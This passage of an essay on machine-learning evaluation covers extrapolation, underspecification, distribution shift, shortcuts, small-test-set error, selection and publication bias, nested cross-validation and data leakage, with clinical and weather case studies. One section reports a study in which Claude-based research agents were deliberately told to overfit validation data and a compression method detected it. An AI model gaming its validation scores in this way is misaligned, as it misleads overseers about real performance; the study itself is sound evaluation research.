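Suppose a student times a pendulum one metre long and never lets it swing more than 10 degrees to either side. For very small swings, the period is *T*₀ = 2π√(*L*/*g*), or about 2.006 seconds, where *L* is the length and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. For larger swings, the period grows with the amplitude θ, measured in radians:

$$T(\theta)=T_0\left(1+\frac{\theta^2}{16}+\frac{11\,\theta^4}{3072}+\dots\right)$$

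At 10 degrees, the correction is 0.19%, or about 4 milliseconds. At 90 degrees, the true period is 18% longer than *T*₀.

Suppose each timing has a random error of 0.5%, and the student collects 100 timings at amplitudes spread evenly from 0 to 10 degrees. On new timings from the same range, the typical error is 0.500% for the correct formula and 0.503% for a model that ignores amplitude. A test set of 100 timings measures such an error only to within about 7% of its value, which is too imprecise to distinguish the two models.

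The student might instead fit the formula *T* = *a*(1 + *c*θ²) and estimate *c* from the data. The true value of *c* is 1/16, or 0.0625, but the standard error of the estimate is 0.055. Even if the estimate were exactly right, a 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.17. At 90 degrees, the values of *c* in that interval give periods from 11% shorter than *T*₀ to 42% longer.

With about 7,800 timings, the standard error would shrink to a tenth of the true value. The extra timings help only because the student assumed that the correction is proportional to θ². A flexible network is not restricted to that form, so it could match the true period perfectly up to 10 degrees and give any answer beyond that. Even unlimited timings of small swings would not reveal the fault. A single timing at 90 degrees would show that the model that ignores amplitude is wrong, because its prediction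 there would be off by 36 times the measurement error.

Rowan argues that the assumed form of a model largely determines whether it can generalise in his sense. He regards data from physical systems as solutions of short, simple equations, and thinks that only models restricted to such equations can recover the mechanism. For example, a student who starts from the pendulum's equation of motion needs to find only the ratio *g*/*L*, which they can estimate from small swings.

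### Models with equal scores and different predictions

D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology in which having the right equations is not enough. Their model divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people and has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection *D*. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine that difference but neither parameter separately.

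An epidemic has a growth rate of 0.1 per day if infections last 2 days and β = 0.6, or if they last 20 days and β = 0.15. The model predicts that 1.5% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and 30% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so the equations were exactly right, but the forecast still depended on the value of *D* from which the fitting started. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence, such as clinical data on how long people stay infectious.

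D'Amour and colleagues' second example is an overparameterised network with random, fixed weights in its first layer and trained weights in its second. They used the minimum-norm fit, which is also what gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. As the network and dataset grow, any two networks with different random first layers have the same in-distribution error. Yet D'Amour and colleagues could find a small shift of the inputs that roughly tripled one network's error and hardly affected the other's. They chose this shift to do as much harm as possible, so the example proves that the weakness exists but doesn't show how often an ordinary change of conditions would trigger it.

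Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use one in place of another with little loss of accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues trained 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure, each using a different choice among such variants. The training data came from British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. The models had similar errors on held-out British participants, but their errors varied much more on participants classed as non-British. A model's rank on the British test set barely predicted its rank on the non-British participants (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation).

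D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks. They trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training. The versions' scores varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of photographs from that camera type was unlikely to explain the difference (*p* = 0.007).

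More recently, Wei, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers*, trained networks to predict how two reacting chemicals spread. They compared a purely data-driven network with their own method, which uses the governing equations to adjust the network to each new case. With 900 training examples that started from random patterns, both had errors below 0.01 on new random patterns. When the chemicals started in regular geometric shapes instead, the data-driven network's error rose by orders of magnitude, while the error of their method rose from 0.0029 to 0.0046.

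Variation between seeds also weakens comparisons between models. If two training runs of the same design can differ substantially, a similar difference between two designs is poor evidence that one is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to a statistical test for medical imaging and finds, in preliminary simulations, that researchers need stronger evidence to claim an improvement.

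Retraining with new seeds is an easy way to check for underspecification, but agreement between the runs does not rule it out. The runs share a design and a training method, so they may all produce the same wrong predictions where data are missing. In the pendulum example, a method biased towards flat functions would produce models whose predictions do not depend on amplitude, whatever the seed.

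### How conditions can change

The probability of an input *x* and outcome *y* together is *P*(*x*)*P*(*y* | *x*), and either factor can change between training and use. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *P*(*x*), changes, but the relation between input and outcome, *P*(*y* | *x*), stays the same. The pendulum at 90 degrees is an example, because gravity works as before but the student has no data at that angle.

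More data from the same source can overcome covariate shift if the source occasionally supplies the inputs that matter. For example, if one molecule in a hundred belongs to the chemical family of interest, 300 measurements include about three molecules from that family, and 30,000 include about 300. If the source never supplies that family, extra measurements will not help unless the model's assumptions also hold for it. Otherwise, the model needs data from another source or a better assumption.

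Slow drift can have the same effect. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) reports that AI weather and climate models predict temperatures too low for today's climate. Their training data centre on a period 25 to 30 years before the dates they predict.

A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is harder to deal with, because the same input now leads to a different outcome. A second laboratory may measure the same compound under different assay conditions and get another value, or a drug may work differently when patients receive it alongside other care. More data from the original source would only refine the model's estimate of a relation that no longer holds. Correcting the model requires data from the new setting or knowledge of what changed.

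Shortcuts are features that predict the outcome in the original setting but stop predicting it reliably elsewhere. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) divides the input into core features, whose distribution for each outcome stays the same across settings, and spurious features, whose distribution changes. Shortcuts are the spurious features. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. A model trained on the output of a single simulator can similarly learn to rely on that simulator's quirks.

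Suppose half of 300 lesions are cancerous, and the presence of ink correctly indicates whether a lesion is cancerous in 98% of the images. A model that checks only for ink scores 98% on a random test set, while a model that examines the lesion itself might score 90%. In a clinic with the same proportion of cancers but where nobody has marked the lesions yet, the ink model calls everything benign and scores 50%, even though it did better on the test. Ink gives the wrong diagnosis in only six of the 300 images, and an overparameterised model can memorise those six while using the ink for the rest.

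With 30,000 images, the ink suggests the wrong diagnosis in 600, so training pushes the model much harder to use the lesion as well. This may be enough if the lesion alone reveals the diagnosis. But if the doctors had information that the photograph lacks, the ink still helps predict the diagnosis in the original setting, however many images the team collects. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure rather than underspecification, because the most accurate model for the training source uses the ink. They would expect every retrained version to have the same defect.

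*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) describes an extreme case in which some combinations of feature and outcome never occur in the training data. If every image of a cancer shows ink and no image of a benign lesion does, a model cannot learn to tell the ink from the disease by training on more images of the same kind.

Models trained on very small datasets can easily learn shortcuts. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests sound classifiers that learn each class from one or five recordings. Accuracy fell when the background noise no longer matched the class, and fell further when test recordings shared their background with examples of a different class. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that models that rely on shortcuts can have high average accuracy but still perform unacceptably badly on some subgroups, including in medical data.

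### Predicting who will respond to antipsychotic drugs

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, measured how well clinical models predict outcomes in a new trial. They used data from five randomised trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with four-week outcomes for 1,513 patients. The trials used the same symptom scale and collected similar information at the start, so a model had an unusually good chance of transferring between them. Two trials enrolled adults with chronic illness, one enrolled adults in their first episode, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers.

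The models used 217 predictors, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict whether a patient would be in remission after four weeks. The main method was the elastic net, a linear model with a penalty on its weights. Two of the trials had fewer patients (99 and 182) than predictors. Chekroud and colleagues reported balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of remissions and non-remissions that a model identifies correctly. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

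| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Results significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training patients themselves | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial (cross-validation) | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from each of the other trials | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from one trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

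The fall from 0.72 to 0.60 is ordinary overfitting, which cross-validation detects. The further fall to 0.54 appears only when the model is tested on other trials. Part of this second fall may come from how the team chose the penalty. They tried 400 settings and reported the cross-validation score of the best one, which makes 0.60 slightly too high. Even so, a model that clearly beat guessing in its own trial was usually no better than guessing in another. The pattern was the same with random forests, which can capture interactions between predictors, and with other definitions of a good outcome.

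Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. The patients may differ too much between trials, the trials may not have recorded the information that matters, or outcomes may depend on the context of each trial. That context includes recruitment rules and treatment protocols, which are the same for everyone in a trial, so no model can learn their effect from a single trial, however many patients it enrolled. For these traits, the effective sample size is the number of trials, which is five. A model trained on four trials has only four examples of a protocol to learn from, which may be why pooling the data did not help.

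The study covers one illness and short-term outcomes, and the models were weak to begin with, so it doesn't show that clinical models in general fail to transfer.

### Weather models and unseen extremes

AI weather models learn from decades of global data, but the most violent storms make up very little of it. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the training data contains none of these storms. They retrained FourCastNet, a network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, on weather from 1979 to 2015.

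The team trained one version on the full record. For another, they removed every snapshot in which air pressure at sea level anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly corresponds to tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. These snapshots made up a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random from snapshots without strong cyclones. They trained each version five times from different starting weights, then tested all of them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

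The full and control versions forecast the storms' intensification fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. The version trained without strong cyclones failed. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the first two versions' forecasts reached pressures below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. The third version's forecasts stayed above 980 for all five days. When a forecast began with a cyclone stronger than any in the training data, this version predicted that the cyclone would weaken. All five training runs had this fault, so comparing them would not have revealed it.

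The three versions were similarly accurate on ordinary weather and on Category 1 and 2 cyclones. A standard global score would not have shown the problem either.

Sun and colleagues also removed strong cyclones in one ocean basin at a time from the training data. The models could still predict some intensification in that basin, apparently by learning from similar storms elsewhere. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in this way, even though they remained in every training set. These storms can have equally low pressure, but different physical processes drive them.

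In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three leading AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES across all weather in 2020. But HRES was more accurate at almost every forecast range for events that broke local records that year (162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind, counted by location and time). The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

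Two studies from October 2026 dispute that conclusion. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) point out that a model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one of them. A forecast of the average looks bad when researchers examine only days that turned out extreme. Suppose tomorrow's temperature has a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, so a perfect forecast of the average is 38°C, and the record is 40°C. On days when the record falls, the temperature averages about 41°C, so the forecast is 3°C too low. On days above 42°C, it is almost 5°C too low. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the forecast of the average is perfect.

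Zhang and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by also selecting cases in which the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the record. HRES still did better. Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by testing AI models that produce many possible forecasts and scoring them on all days, so that false alarms counted as well as missed records. Three days ahead, two such models predicted the occurrence of record heat 21% and 24% better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of heat records lay above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI models. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, so that gap arose mostly because the ensemble's range was too narrow. The AI models still had better overall scores after the correction.

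Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles on the weather of 2022 and also found that AI had an advantage over a physics-based ensemble for heat and cold records. For heat, the advantage grew as they raised the threshold further above the old record. However, only 28 readings exceeded the highest threshold, and three of the four AI models did worse than the physics-based ensemble on those readings. Their better scores came from fewer false alarms. Results for wind were mixed, and some rankings depended on which reference data represented the true weather.

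These results refute the general claim that AI models cannot forecast beyond local records. They do not overturn the experiment by Sun and colleagues. Both versions of their model had the same training objective and were tested on the same 20 storms, so neither averaging nor the choice of cases can explain why only one version failed. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that a heat record in one place may resemble weather a global model has learned from elsewhere. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, removed strong tropical cyclones in every part of the world from the training data. However, their result comes from one older model. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), which withheld 96 extreme storm windows from a rainfall model's training data, still treats it as unsettled whether models that learn only from data can go beyond the strongest events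 they were trained on.

### When in-distribution accuracy is a good guide

Models that predict better in distribution often predict better out of distribution too. D'Amour and colleagues compared an image classifier with a larger one that was pretrained on many more images. The larger model's accuracy was 86.2% on the standard test, against 75.9% for the smaller one. It scored 52.0% against 25.9% on photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings, and 55.5% against 19.7% on heavily pixelated images. In work they cite, increasing both data and model size led to similar gains on many other tests.

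Newer weather models show the same tendency. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational ones improved on the physics-based ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than across the whole globe. A team therefore has good reason to choose a much better model over a poor one, even for new conditions.

The in-distribution score is a weaker guide to performance under new conditions when the candidates have nearly equal scores. Among 50 versions of the smaller image classifier that differed only in their seeds, standard accuracy varied by about 0.1 percentage points, while accuracy on pixelated images varied by about 2.4. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between the two. The in-distribution score is also a poor guide when the important cases barely affect the average, as with Category 5 cyclones in a global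 score. When a model relies on a shortcut, the ranking can even reverse. The ink model scores eight points higher than the lesion model in the original hospital but lower in the new clinic.

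## How much can chance and repeated tries inflate a score from few data?

A score from a few dozen test cases can be far from a model's true accuracy, even when the cases come from the right source and were not used in training. Chance alone is as likely to lower a score as to raise it. Reported scores are too high on average when a team tries many models and reports the best one, or when journals publish mainly studies with high scores.

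### The precision of a small test set

Suppose the chemistry team holds back 50 of its 300 molecules and asks a model only whether each one binds strongly. The model gets 40 right, a score of 80%. If its true accuracy on such molecules is *p*, a score from 50 independent cases has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/50). A 95% confidence interval contains every value of *p* for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors:

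$$|0.80-p|\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{50}}$$

If a model classifies 40 of 50 molecules correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 67% to 89%. With 400 correct out of 500, it would run from 76% to 83%. Halving the width takes about four times as many cases. If the 50 molecules come from only a few chemical series, their effective sample size is smaller and the interval should be wider.

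Chance can also make one model look better than another. Suppose a second model gets 43 of the same 50 molecules right. It may have corrected five of the first model's mistakes and made two new ones. If the models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the second model would be right in at least five of the seven 23% of the time.

### Why cross-validation error bars are too narrow

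Cross-validation would let the team use all 300 molecules for testing. Researchers often compute its error bar by dividing the standard deviation of the individual errors by the square root of their number, which assumes that the errors are independent. They are not, because in tenfold cross-validation any two of the ten models share eight-ninths of their training data, and each molecule used to test one model is also used to train the other nine.

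Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, show how this affects the error bar. Let *a*₁ be the variance of one error, *a*₂ the covariance of two errors in the same group, and *a*₃ the covariance of two errors in different groups. With *n* cases in *K* groups, the average error *ē* has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac1n\Big[a_1+\Big(\frac nK-1\Big)a_2+\Big(n-\frac nK\Big)a_3\Big]$$

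The usual error bar includes only *a*₁ and leaves out the two covariances, which are typically positive, so the bar is too narrow. Bates and colleagues ran one simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 features, only four of which mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they needed to be about 1.6 times wider to reach the intended 10%.

The usual formula underestimated the variance by a factor of 2.65. An average correlation of only 0.019 between errors is enough to cause this, since 1 + 89 × 0.019 is about 2.7. The 90 test results provided roughly as much information as 34 independent ones.

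Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured the error in cross-validation scores for brain imaging, where the typical study has about 90 observations. He compared the scores with accuracy on 10,000 new simulated cases and checked the results against real scans. For a two-way classification, he suggests allowing for errors of about 15 percentage points either way with 30 cases, 10 with 100, 6 with 300 and 3 with 1,000. These bounds cover 90% of results, and correlated observations or unstable models can widen them.

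A cross-validation score is also a poor guide to the error of the particular model a team will use. Bates and colleagues distinguish that error from the average error of models that the same method would produce from many datasets of the same size. They proved that, for ordinary least squares with Gaussian noise and more cases than features, the score is statistically independent of the particular model's error when the inputs are held fixed. This is because the score depends only on the residuals, the parts of the labels that the fit leaves unexplained, while the model's true error depends only on its fitted weights, and in this setting the weights and residuals are independent.

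If another team measured the same molecules again, its cross-validation score would therefore be as good a guide to the first team's model as the first team's own score. The proof doesn't cover overparameterised models, but Bates and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similarly weak relationship between score and model performance more widely.

### Small test sets in a study of depression

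In *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of a small test set from that of a small training set. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish people with depression from healthy people, using 58,255 features from each brain scan. Accuracy on the full sample of 1,868 people was 61%.

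They then drew 1,000 random samples of each size from 4 to 150 people. For each person in a sample, they trained a model on the others and tested it on that person. The scores ranged from 10% to 95% with 20 people, and from 35% to 81% with 100.

Next, the team trained one classifier on 1,254 people and varied only the test set. Its scores still ranged from 35% to 95% on test sets of 20 people, and from 51% to 79% on test sets of 100. When they trained classifiers on 20 people and tested them on 300, no score was above 69%. The misleadingly high scores therefore came mainly from small test sets. A dummy classifier that ignored the scans showed the same pattern, so neither the scans nor the number of parameters was needed to produce it.

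### The best of many tries

Suppose a classifier guesses at random on *n* cases, half of them positive. Its score averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. If a team tries *k* independent classifiers of this kind and keeps the best, the expected score is approximately

$$0.5+c_k\,\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n}$$

where *c*ₖ is about 1.5 for 10 tries, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

| Useless classifiers tried | Best score on 50 cases | Best score on 300 cases | Best score on 1,000 cases |
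|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 61% | 54% | 52% |
| 100 | 68% | 57% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 59% | 55% |

Each of these classifiers would score about 50% on new cases. Picking the highest scorer also overstates the accuracy of useful models. If 100 independent models each have a true accuracy of 80%, the highest score on 50 cases will be about 93%.

A team can easily reach 1,000 tries without planning to. Four architectures, five sets of features, five random seeds and ten stopping times give that many combinations. Stopping times are easy to overlook, but a team that checks the test error after every pass through the data and keeps the best version has used the test set to choose among all those versions. Many combinations make nearly the same predictions, so they amount to fewer than 1,000 independent tries and inflate the score by less than the amount in the table.

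Varoquaux ran such a search on real brain scans from one person who had looked at pictures of faces and places. He swapped the labels in every other session, so the scans could no longer predict them and the true accuracy was 50%. He then tried almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and image smoothing. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. The best score was 57% with six sessions and 71% with four.

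A model with an inflated score may still be the best candidate. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, examined how often a search chooses the wrong setting. A hyperparameter is a setting that training does not adjust, such as the strength of a penalty on large weights. Overtuning occurs when a search replaces its current best setting with one that has a better validation score but predicts new cases less well.

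Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs, leaving out runs in which tuning barely improved the test score. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning. In about 10%, the final setting was worse than the default or the first one tried. In a closer analysis of 14,400 runs, overtuning was less common with 5,000 cases than with 500, and with repeated cross-validation than with a single validation set. It was more common with flexible models than with a penalised linear one. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) raises the same concern about data preparation choices, which can also overfit the test data.

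### Separating choosing from testing

Nested cross-validation keeps the cases that test a model out of every choice that produced it. With 300 molecules, it works as follows:

1. Set aside one group of 30 molecules.
2. Run an ordinary cross-validation on the other 270 to choose the features, architecture, penalty and stopping time.
3. Train a model with those choices on all 270 and test it once on the 30.
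4. Repeat this for each of the other nine groups and average the ten scores.

Each of the ten rounds may choose different settings, so the score measures the whole procedure, including the choice of settings. To get a final model, the team runs the procedure once more on all 300 molecules. The drawback is mostly the extra computing time. With 100 settings to compare and ten groups in the inner cross-validation too, the team must train about 10,000 models instead of 1,000.

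Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, simulated datasets of pure noise, on which the true accuracy was 50%. Each had 50 features and between 20 and 1,000 cases. Selecting features and settings using all the cases before cross-validating, which is a form of leakage, gave scores well above 50% in small samples and still too high with 1,000 cases. Nested cross-validation and a single held-out test set gave scores close to 50% at every sample size.

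Most of the inflation came from feature selection. When Vabalas and colleagues nested the tuning but selected features using all the cases, the scores stayed clearly above 50%. When they nested the feature selection but tuned using all the cases, the scores were close to 50%. They note that tuning could matter more in a study that relies less on feature selection.

Nested cross-validation removes the bias from choices made inside the procedure, but the score is still imprecise if there are few cases. It also can't correct for choices made outside the procedure. If a team runs ten nested cross-validations, each with a different way of cleaning the data, and reports the highest score, selection will tend to inflate that score.

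### Why smaller studies report higher accuracy

In several fields, larger studies report lower accuracy, even though more training data should not make a model predict worse. Vabalas and colleagues collected 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. The median sample was 80 people, and accuracy correlated with the logarithm of sample size at −0.70. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* reports correlations between accuracy and sample size of −0.41 for studies of established schizophrenia and −0.59 for studies of first episodes, after excluding one outlier.

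Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, found that small schizophrenia studies could reach accuracies of 90% or more, but the highest accuracy fell below 70% in studies with more than 150 people per group. Flint and colleagues note that small depression studies reported accuracies of 80% or more, while the 49 teams in a competition that used scans from 2,240 people reached only 60% to 65% on a large independent test set.

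Chance alone makes the scores of small studies more variable, but it lowers them as often as it raises them, so it cannot explain this pattern. Selection within each study raises the average score, and raises it more in small samples.

Publication bias can make published accuracy fall as samples grow, even if every team tests a single model and all the models are equally good. Suppose the true accuracy is always 61% and journals publish only studies that score 70% or more. About 28% of studies with 20 test cases would be published, with an average score of 74%. Only 4% of studies with 100 test cases would be published, with an average score of 71%.

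Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, tried to estimate how much of the published accuracy comes from each source. They write the accuracy that a team obtains from *n* cases as

$$y_n=A+\alpha n^{\beta}+w_n,\qquad w_n\sim N\!\left(\frac{\zeta}{\sqrt n},\ \frac{c^2}{n}\right)$$

*A* is the accuracy that models in the field would approach with unlimited data, and α*n*^β is a negative term that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The random term *w*ₙ represents chance, and its positive average, ζ/√*n*, represents overfitting to the test set. The team publishes only if *yₙ* exceeds a threshold, which is lower for larger studies. Saidi and colleagues then look for the parameter values that best reproduce the published scores.

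| Diagnosis from brain scans | Estimated limit *A* (95% interval) | Accuracy in a later large study | Sample size of that study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

The first two large studies fall within the estimated ranges. The autism study falls below its range. Saidi and colleagues take this as a sign that better models may be possible, but it could equally mean that their correction was too small. They acknowledge that nobody knows the true limits, which makes the estimates hard to check.

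Their model also leaves out the possibility that small studies recruit more uniform samples. Schnack and Kahn argue that a small study can easily find patients of similar age and stage of illness, whose brains may differ from healthy ones in similar ways, while a large study has to recruit more widely. By their formula, if a model is 90% accurate in one uniform group, and a second group shares half of the brain differences that the model relies on, a model trained on both groups would be about 87% accurate. The original model would be only about 74% accurate in the second group.

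On this account, the high accuracy of a small study can be real but apply only to patients like those it recruited. Flint and colleagues drew their samples at random from one large collection, so uniform recruitment cannot explain the extreme scores they found, though it may still contribute to those in published studies. Varoquaux also cites an autism study in which combining data from different sites improved predictions, so more varied samples do not always reduce accuracy.

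Testing the model on new patients from the same clinic, recruited under the same rules, would help distinguish between the explanations for a high score. The score should fall in this test if chance, selection or publication bias inflated it, but if it reflects a uniform sample, it should fall only when the model is tested on other kinds of patients.

The conditions that can inflate scores persist in newer research. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, a systematic review, found that most of the studies it covered had fewer than 100 participants and that many selected features before splitting the data.

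### Reusing a test set

Researchers often look at a test score, change the model and test it on the same cases again. This reuse is adaptive because each new model depends on earlier scores, and in principle it can inflate the score more than picking the best model from a fixed list.

Suppose someone writes 100 random lists of yes/no answers for the test cases and learns only each list's score. They reverse every list that scores below 50%, then take a majority vote for each case. The vote would score about 87% on 50 cases and 60% on 1,000, compared with 68% and 54% for the best single list, but it would be useless on new cases. In the worst case, the inflation from *t* adaptive tests on *n* cases grows roughly as √(*t*/*n*), whereas for *t* models fixed in advance it grows as √(log *t*/*n*).

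Researchers rarely behave like this. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews evidence that heavy reuse of test data has often done little damage. When researchers built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks, accuracy dropped, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over to the new ones. Another analysis covered more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where contestants could consult public leaderboards repeatedly. It compared those leaderboards with final results on separate data and found little overfitting. One explanation is that competing models tend to make similar predictions, so they count as fewer independent tries. Another is that benchmarks with many classes are harder to overfit.

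That evidence is less reassuring for a test set of 50 cases. Varoquaux examined a Kaggle competition on diagnosing schizophrenia, with 30 people in the public test set and 28 in the private one. The two scores for the same method commonly differed by as much as 15 percentage points. He also considers the reusable holdout, which adds noise to some reported scores so that researchers cannot overfit to them. This limits the harm from reusing a test set but cannot make a small one more precise.

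### Compression in research agents

Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation for why reuse does little harm, which is that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. A short description has little room for the quirks of individual validation cases. If there are only *M* possible descriptions, fixed before anyone sees the *n* validation cases, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the validation error of every corresponding model lies within

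$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true in-distribution error.

They used AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus, because a fresh agent remembers nothing from an earlier run. An explorer agent changed a model and saw its validation score, for up to several hundred rounds. A compressor agent then summarised the strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens (words or fragments of words). A reproducer agent received only this summary, the training data and some starter code. The eight tasks included classifying images, predicting income from census data and training a language model.

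Bertran and colleagues checked 41 points at which an explorer had reached a new best score. With either summary length, the reproducer's validation result was better than the explorer's or within 5% of it at 38 of those points. Without a summary, reproducers only matched the explorers' first attempts, so the summaries carried useful information.

In another experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. On all eight tasks, it matched or slightly beat an explorer that saw full scores when both were tested on separate holdout data.

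The team also made agents overfit on purpose. They gave explorers direct access to the validation cases and told them to maximise the validation score. In several tasks, they made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer's score at all 38 of these checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. The method therefore detected every case of severe overfitting, with a false alarm rate of 9%. However, these agents mostly trained on the validation cases directly, which is a much cruder form of overfitting than picking a lucky seed or set of features.

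The main experiments used large validation sets, with 5,000 to 50,000 cases in the classification tasks. With 5,000 cases, at most 50 models and yes-or-no feedback, the general formula limits the gap between validation accuracy and true accuracy to 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 points after seven new best scores. With 50 cases, the limits would be 24 and 47 points, too wide to show that a model that scores 80% is any good.

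## How does information about the test cases leak into training?

A team that tests its model only once, on a large test set, can still report too high a score if information about the test cases reached the model before the test. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts leakage into eight types in three groups.

| Group | Type | What goes wrong |
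|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | No test set | Researchers score the model on its training cases |
| | Joint preprocessing | They fill gaps or create extra cases using all the data |
| | Joint feature selection | They choose features using all the data |
| | Duplicates | The same case appears in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | Illegitimate features | An input stands in for the outcome |
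| Test set not from the distribution of interest | Temporal leakage | Some training data come from after the test period |
| | Dependence between the sets | Both sets contain the same people or related units |
| | Sampling bias | The test cases do not represent the population in the claim |

The simplest kind of leak occurs when the same case appears in both a model's training data and the data used to evaluate it. LIT-PCBA is a benchmark for finding molecules that act on any of 15 proteins. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) reports that 2,491 inactive molecules occur in both the benchmark's training set and its validation set. A model can classify these molecules correctly just by memorising them.

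Researchers sometimes create the copies themselves. If few patients in a dataset have a disease, a team may oversample, repeating those patients' rows until the two groups are equal in size. If the team does this before splitting the data, the same patient can end up in both the training and test sets. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared the AUC of leaky and correct versions of the same analyses on up to 2,047 datasets. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. Oversampling inflated the AUC by an average of 0.25 in samples of 50 cases and 0.07 in samples of 2,000. Using all the data to put features on a common scale, which textbooks often warn against, added only about 0.005 even with 50 cases. Scaling uses each feature's average and spread and ignores the labels.

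A feature is illegitimate if a model would not have it when making a real prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted hypertension partly from whether patients took drugs for hypertension, which a doctor would not yet know when diagnosing a new patient. The surgical ink in the skin lesion images is similar because doctors had used it to mark lesions they already found suspicious. Judging whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the field and of the model's purpose. The same drug record, for example, would be a reasonable input for predicting which treated patients will have a stroke.

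Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate a test set from the wrong distribution with a study of tissue images. The aim was to predict gene mutations in new patients, but the training and test sets contained different images of the same patients. They also count sampling bias as leakage, as in an autism study that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. No information about the test cases reaches the training data in the autism study, so it is leakage only in their wider sense, which covers any misleading link between inputs and outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data.

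### Splitting one patient's data

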